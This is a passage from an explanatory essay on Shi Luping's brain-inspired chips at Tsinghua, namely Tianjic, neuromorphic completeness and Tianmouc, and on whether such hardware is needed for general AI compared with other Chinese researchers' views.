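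Shi's known statements do not support the strongest version of the claim, that AGI is impossible without brain-inspired computing. In a 2021 interview with Xinhua, he called general AI with human characteristics "one of the best ways" to handle uncertain problems, and his team wrote that incompatible hardware slows progress toward AGI, not that it prevents it. The word "cornerstone" is stronger, but it applies to people who have already chosen to join the two routes. In the team's 2024 review, Zhang, Ma and colleagues wrote only that brain-inspired computing could "potentially" provide a general-purpose computing infrastructure. These statements fit the weaker claim that brain-inspired computing would bring AGI sooner or more cheaply.

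Shi also seems to prefer combining brain-inspired computing with conventional networks to replacing them. In the Tianjic paper, Pei and colleagues wanted a platform that supported the "prevailing" artificial neural networks (ANNs) alongside models from neuroscience, and large language models are ANNs. The 2025 teaching chatbot from his group uses a language model as a component. But the Tianjic paper appeared more than three years before ChatGPT, and someone can build hardware for ANNs without believing that ever larger ones are the way forward. In the statements found, Shi does not say what part large language models should play in a general system.

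### How Tianjic runs two kinds of network

ANNs and spiking neural networks (SNNs) can share circuits because units in both weight their incoming signals and add them up, though the two kinds of unit use the total differently.

Tianjic's designers divided the chip into many small cores, whose parts can be set to run in ANN or SNN mode. In ANN mode, a core handles continuous numbers and does not need to store its previous state. In SNN mode, it keeps that state, lets it decay and checks it against the threshold. Cores in different modes can run at the same time and exchange signals, so an ANN that recognizes objects can send its output to an SNN that tracks how a scene changes.

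According to Tsinghua University's survey, the second-generation chip has about 40,000 neurons and 10 million synapses. This is small by the standards of language models. If each synapse held one parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters would need 700 chips. The team also built a board with 25 chips, and 28 of these boards could store the model, though it might not run well on them.

According to Tsinghua's announcement, Tianjic is 20% denser than TrueNorth, an earlier brain-inspired chip from IBM, and has ten times the speed and 100 times the internal bandwidth. TrueNorth was built for spiking networks, so the comparison supports the hybrid design over a purely spiking one, but it doesn't show how Tianjic would compare with the graphics processors (GPUs) that run large models. Pei and colleagues did report better efficiency than a GPU, but on networks small enough to keep their weights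 on the chip, which avoids most of the data movement that makes large models expensive to run.

### The riderless bicycle

The team demonstrated the chip on a bicycle that balanced and steered itself. Pei and colleagues ran several networks at once on a single Tianjic:

- a convolutional network, a kind of ANN designed for images, detected objects;
- a continuous attractor network, a model from neuroscience in which a patch of activity follows a moving target, tracked a person;
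- an SNN recognized spoken commands;
- a multilayer perceptron, one of the simplest ANNs, controlled balance;
- a further network with spiking units combined their outputs and chose what the bicycle should do.

The demonstration is good evidence for the engineering claim. A small chip ran networks from both traditions without a separate processor for each. Each network also had to respond in real time, because a bicycle that corrects its balance half a second late falls over. Xinhua's *Chinese scientists develop new type of brain-inspired chip* (2019) reported that the bicycle could "even make independent decisions". Those decisions were about riding, and the researchers chose the tasks and assigned a network to each in advance.

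In 2021 Shi described a system with "one solution for only one scenario" as narrow AI. The bicycle was less narrow than a speech recognizer because it combined several abilities to do one job, but it did not have to learn a new job. The demonstration would have been stronger evidence about general intelligence if the hybrid had learned something that an ANN with the same resources could not learn.

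Beijing Lynxi Technologies was among the institutions that collaborated on the paper. This gives the project a commercial link, but it does not show that Shi holds shares in the company.

### Neuromorphic completeness

Tianjic could run many kinds of network, but programmers still had to fit each one to the chip. Conventional computing solved this problem long ago. A Turing-complete machine can carry out any algorithm exactly, given enough time and memory, so a compiler can translate the same program for any ordinary processor. Brain-inspired chips had no equivalent standard. According to a commentary republished by the Genetic Literacy Project, each new design required its own programming tools, which made it hard to compare chips running the same algorithm.

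Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2020), a joint team led by Zhang Youhui and Shi, proposed a looser standard in *Nature*. A system is "neuromorphic complete" if, for any function *f* that a Turing machine can compute and any permitted error *ε*, it can produce a function *F* such that

|*F*(*x*) − *f*(*x*)| ≤ *ε*

for every valid input *x*. Turing completeness concerns exact results, whereas this definition lets a designer accept a small error in return for simpler or faster hardware.

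A network of simple units can approximate the curve *f*(*x*) = *x*² between 0 and 1 with straight segments, using roughly one unit per segment. If *n* segments of equal width join points on the curve, the largest error is 1/(4*n*²), which is 0.0025 for ten segments and 0.000025 for a hundred. A robot that can tolerate an error of 0.0025 therefore needs only about ten units for this calculation.

The team proposed separate layers for software, compilation and hardware, so that programmers would not have to rewrite an application for every chip. It demonstrated the scheme with bicycle control, a simulation of flocking birds and QR decomposition (a standard way of factoring a matrix). It mapped such programs onto Tianjic, a GPU and a design based on memristors, which are components that store a value as electrical resistance. The bird simulation and the matrix calculation are not typical neural-network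 tasks, so they are useful evidence that the scheme is general-purpose.

Here, however, "general-purpose" refers to what a system can be programmed to do. A conventional computer also meets the definition of neuromorphic completeness, because it can compute *f* to whatever accuracy the user wants. The definition therefore can't show that AGI requires brain-inspired hardware. If anything, it counts against that claim, because if general intelligence is a matter of computing some computable function, a conventional machine with enough time and memory can compute it too. A brain-inspired chip might do so with less energy or quickly enough to control a body, which would support the weaker claim that such hardware makes it possible to reach AGI sooner or with fewer resources.

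Completeness also leaves out learning. Suppose a computable function could turn everything a household robot has seen into a sensible next action. A neuromorphic-complete system could approximate that function, but someone would still have to find the right weights, and the definition doesn't cover how much data or training that would take. The position paper *Towards "general purpose" brain-inspired computing system* describes completeness as a way to determine a system's "capability boundary" and to check whether software and hardware are compatible. Both are useful to know about a chip, but Shi's complaint in 2021 was about problems with scarce data, which are problems of learning.

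### Tianmouc and the group's later work

The group's next major chip was for sensing. An ordinary image sensor sends out every pixel of every frame, so a higher frame rate or resolution means more data. A sensor with one million pixels, 10 bits per pixel and 10,000 frames per second would produce 100 gigabits a second, far too much for a small robot to process. So engineers usually have to give up some speed, resolution or range of brightness the sensor can handle.

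Tianmouc splits the image into simple elements, which the team calls visual primitives, and assembles them into two pathways, one that carries detailed information for recognizing objects and one that reacts quickly to change. The chip can capture 10,000 frames a second, has 130 decibels of dynamic range and cuts bandwidth by 90%, according to the abstract of the 2024 *Nature* paper, reproduced in Tsinghua University's *The world’s first brain-inspired complementary vision chip, Tianmouc* (2026).

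By the usual convention for image sensors, 130 decibels means that the brightest light the chip can register is about 3 million times as strong as the faintest. The chip's speed matters for driving because a car traveling at 108 kilometers per hour moves a meter between frames of a 30-frame-per-second camera, but only 3 millimeters between frames at 10,000 per second. The team tested the chip in a driving system on open roads, including in cases that ordinary cameras handle poorly.

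In May 2024, after ChatGPT appeared, Shi said of the Tianmouc chip, "This is a perception chip, not a computational one," as quoted by Zhang Tong in *Chinese scientists create world’s fastest vision chip for autonomous cars, defence*. He added that its two pathways allow "decision-making without complete clarity", much as a driver brakes for a shape in the road before working out what it is. This develops his 2021 point about uncertain problems and is the closest his later statements come to an argument about intelligence. But Tianmouc only supplies information. Another system makes the decision, and it could be a conventional ANN or even a large model that accepts images.

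He also made a larger claim for the chip, calling it a breakthrough "in both brain-like computing and brain-like perception" (Yan, 2024, *New chip could revolutionize AI*). Yan attributed much the same view to him in February 2025 (*Nation boldly builds on scientific breakthroughs*). Neither remark is about language models.

The group has also worked on learning, which bears more directly on general intelligence than faster sensing does. In January 2024, Tsinghua University's Center for Brain-Inspired Computing Research announced a spiking model with varied dendrites, the branches through which a neuron receives its input. Branches that respond over different lengths of time can help a model neuron combine a sound from a moment ago with one from a second ago. The center released a paper on hybrid networks in February and another dendrite model, which it applied to seeing motion, in June.

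Tsinghua University's list of Shi's 2025 publications has only two papers, one on the chatbot for liberal-arts teaching and a short conference paper on "dual driven" brain-inspired computing. The university's survey also reports upgraded Tianjic and Tianmouc systems that year. A search found no 2026 research results from the group and no language model running on its chips. SpikingBrain, from Li Guoqi's separate group, is still the closest test of brain-inspired methods in language.

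### From chips to general intelligence

Tsinghua University presents Tianmouc as an addition to Tianjic, the group's software and its robots, together "powerfully driving the progress of artificial general intelligence". This is true only if fast sensing and efficient control are a large part of what is still missing for general intelligence. Some AI researchers think a general system must learn by acting in the world. A robot needs fast sensing to catch a falling glass, even if it can explain gravity.

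Even so, neither chip has been used to demonstrate broad reasoning or a system that keeps learning unfamiliar tasks. Large models have become much better at broad reasoning without brain-inspired hardware. Hybrid chips could still be valuable for continual learning. Researchers could test this by giving a hybrid network and an ordinary ANN the same data, energy and series of new tasks, then comparing how much each learns and forgets.

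Supporters of brain-inspired computing usually argue that the brain is the only known example of general intelligence. They say this in reply to a common objection, that engineers achieved flight without copying birds in detail and can perhaps achieve general intelligence without copying brains. Hannas and colleagues observe that several of the Chinese papers they surveyed emphasize brain-like algorithms, "given the brain's status as the past and current 'gold standard' for intelligent systems".

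The reply gives a good reason to study the brain, but engineers can't tell from a single example which of its features matter. Aerodynamics explains why a curved wing produces lift and why feathers are optional. There is no comparable theory of intelligence, so engineers don't know whether spikes matter, like the wing's curve, or are optional, like the feathers. Shen Xiangyang, a former Microsoft executive quoted by Hannas and colleagues, complains that AI research has no "clear understanding of the nature of intelligence". Guo Aike (郭爱克, 2024), a neuroscientist sympathetic to brain-inspired AI, leaves open in the essay *求索大脑智慧本质，照亮类脑智能之路* whether AI could reach "mind" by a path completely unlike biological evolution.

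In 2021 Shi argued that silicon could support general intelligence as carbon does, so he already accepts that a machine need not share the brain's material. He could reply that organization matters more than material, and that a chip should copy the brain's organization. But a conventional computer can simulate that organization in software, so the remaining case for special hardware again rests on speed and energy.

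Basing algorithms on the brain has some historical support. Hannas and colleagues point to deep reinforcement learning, which combines layered networks inspired by the brain's sensory system with a model of how animals learn from rewards. It formed the basis of AlphaGo, which defeated human champions at Go while running on conventional digital processors. In an interview with 央广网, Zhang Xu also separates the algorithm from the chip. He thinks AI needs a fundamental change of architecture, but he wants to adapt existing systems so that ordinary processors can make better use of their power with brain-inspired algorithms.

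### Zhu, Huang and Tang

Other prominent Chinese scientists want something more than larger language models, but they disagree about what to add. Zhu Songchun, who directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, is the harshest critic. Hannas and colleagues report that he compares the achievements of China's large models to climbing Mount Everest when the goal is to reach the moon. He thinks a general system must handle tasks that nobody defined in advance, set tasks for itself and act on values as well as data. He proposes a cognitive architecture, a design for how a system perceives, reasons and chooses goals. This design does not depend on spiking chips, so Zhu's criticism of large models, even if correct, does not show that Shi is right about hardware.

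Huang Tiejun, the founder of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), has views closer to Shi's. He describes three paths to general AI: models that learn from big data, embodied models that learn by reinforcement, and emulation of the brain. He expects scaling to keep working but thinks general AI will require combining these approaches. His research also overlaps with Shi's, since he invented a very fast camera that records light as spikes.

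Huang makes a stronger claim about structure than Shi's team does. In the program for a 2024 forum on neuromorphic computing, CCF's *CNCC* (2024), he argues that a drone with the latest deep networks is far less intelligent than a fly because artificial networks are much simpler in structure than biological brains. A fly maneuvers better than most drones but cannot follow a spoken instruction, and its advantage may also come partly from its body, its senses and millions of years of evolution. A fruit fly has about 140,000 neurons, only three and a half times as many as one Tianjic chip, so neuron count alone cannot explain the difference.

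Huang's institute has tried to test the idea on a simpler animal. According to the news site 环球网, BAAI built a digital nematode worm with a simulated nervous system and body, which learned by reinforcement to move through liquid in the presence of food. Huang wants researchers to look for neural structures more powerful and efficient than the transformer. The worm shows that a detailed biological model can produce behavior, but researchers would need to compare it with a simpler network to find out whether the detail helped.

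Tang Jie, who founded the AI company Zhipu and has designed several large models, has the least reason to dismiss them. He expects scaling to go much further, though he does not think it guarantees general AI. In a 2024 article quoted by Hannas and colleagues, he wrote that machine intelligence need not work by the same mechanism as the brain, but that studying the brain might inspire better designs. He also thinks human-level AI will need to be embodied in the world.

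Shi's published position falls between Huang's and Tang's. Like Huang, he wants to join the two traditions, and he has spent more than a decade building hardware to do so. Like Tang, he has never said that imitating the brain is the only route to general intelligence. Zeng Yi, who builds general AI from spiking networks, has come much closer to saying so. In October 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared, Zeng said that people could achieve truly meaningful and beneficial AI "only by mirroring the structure of the human brain", its mechanisms and the laws of evolution.
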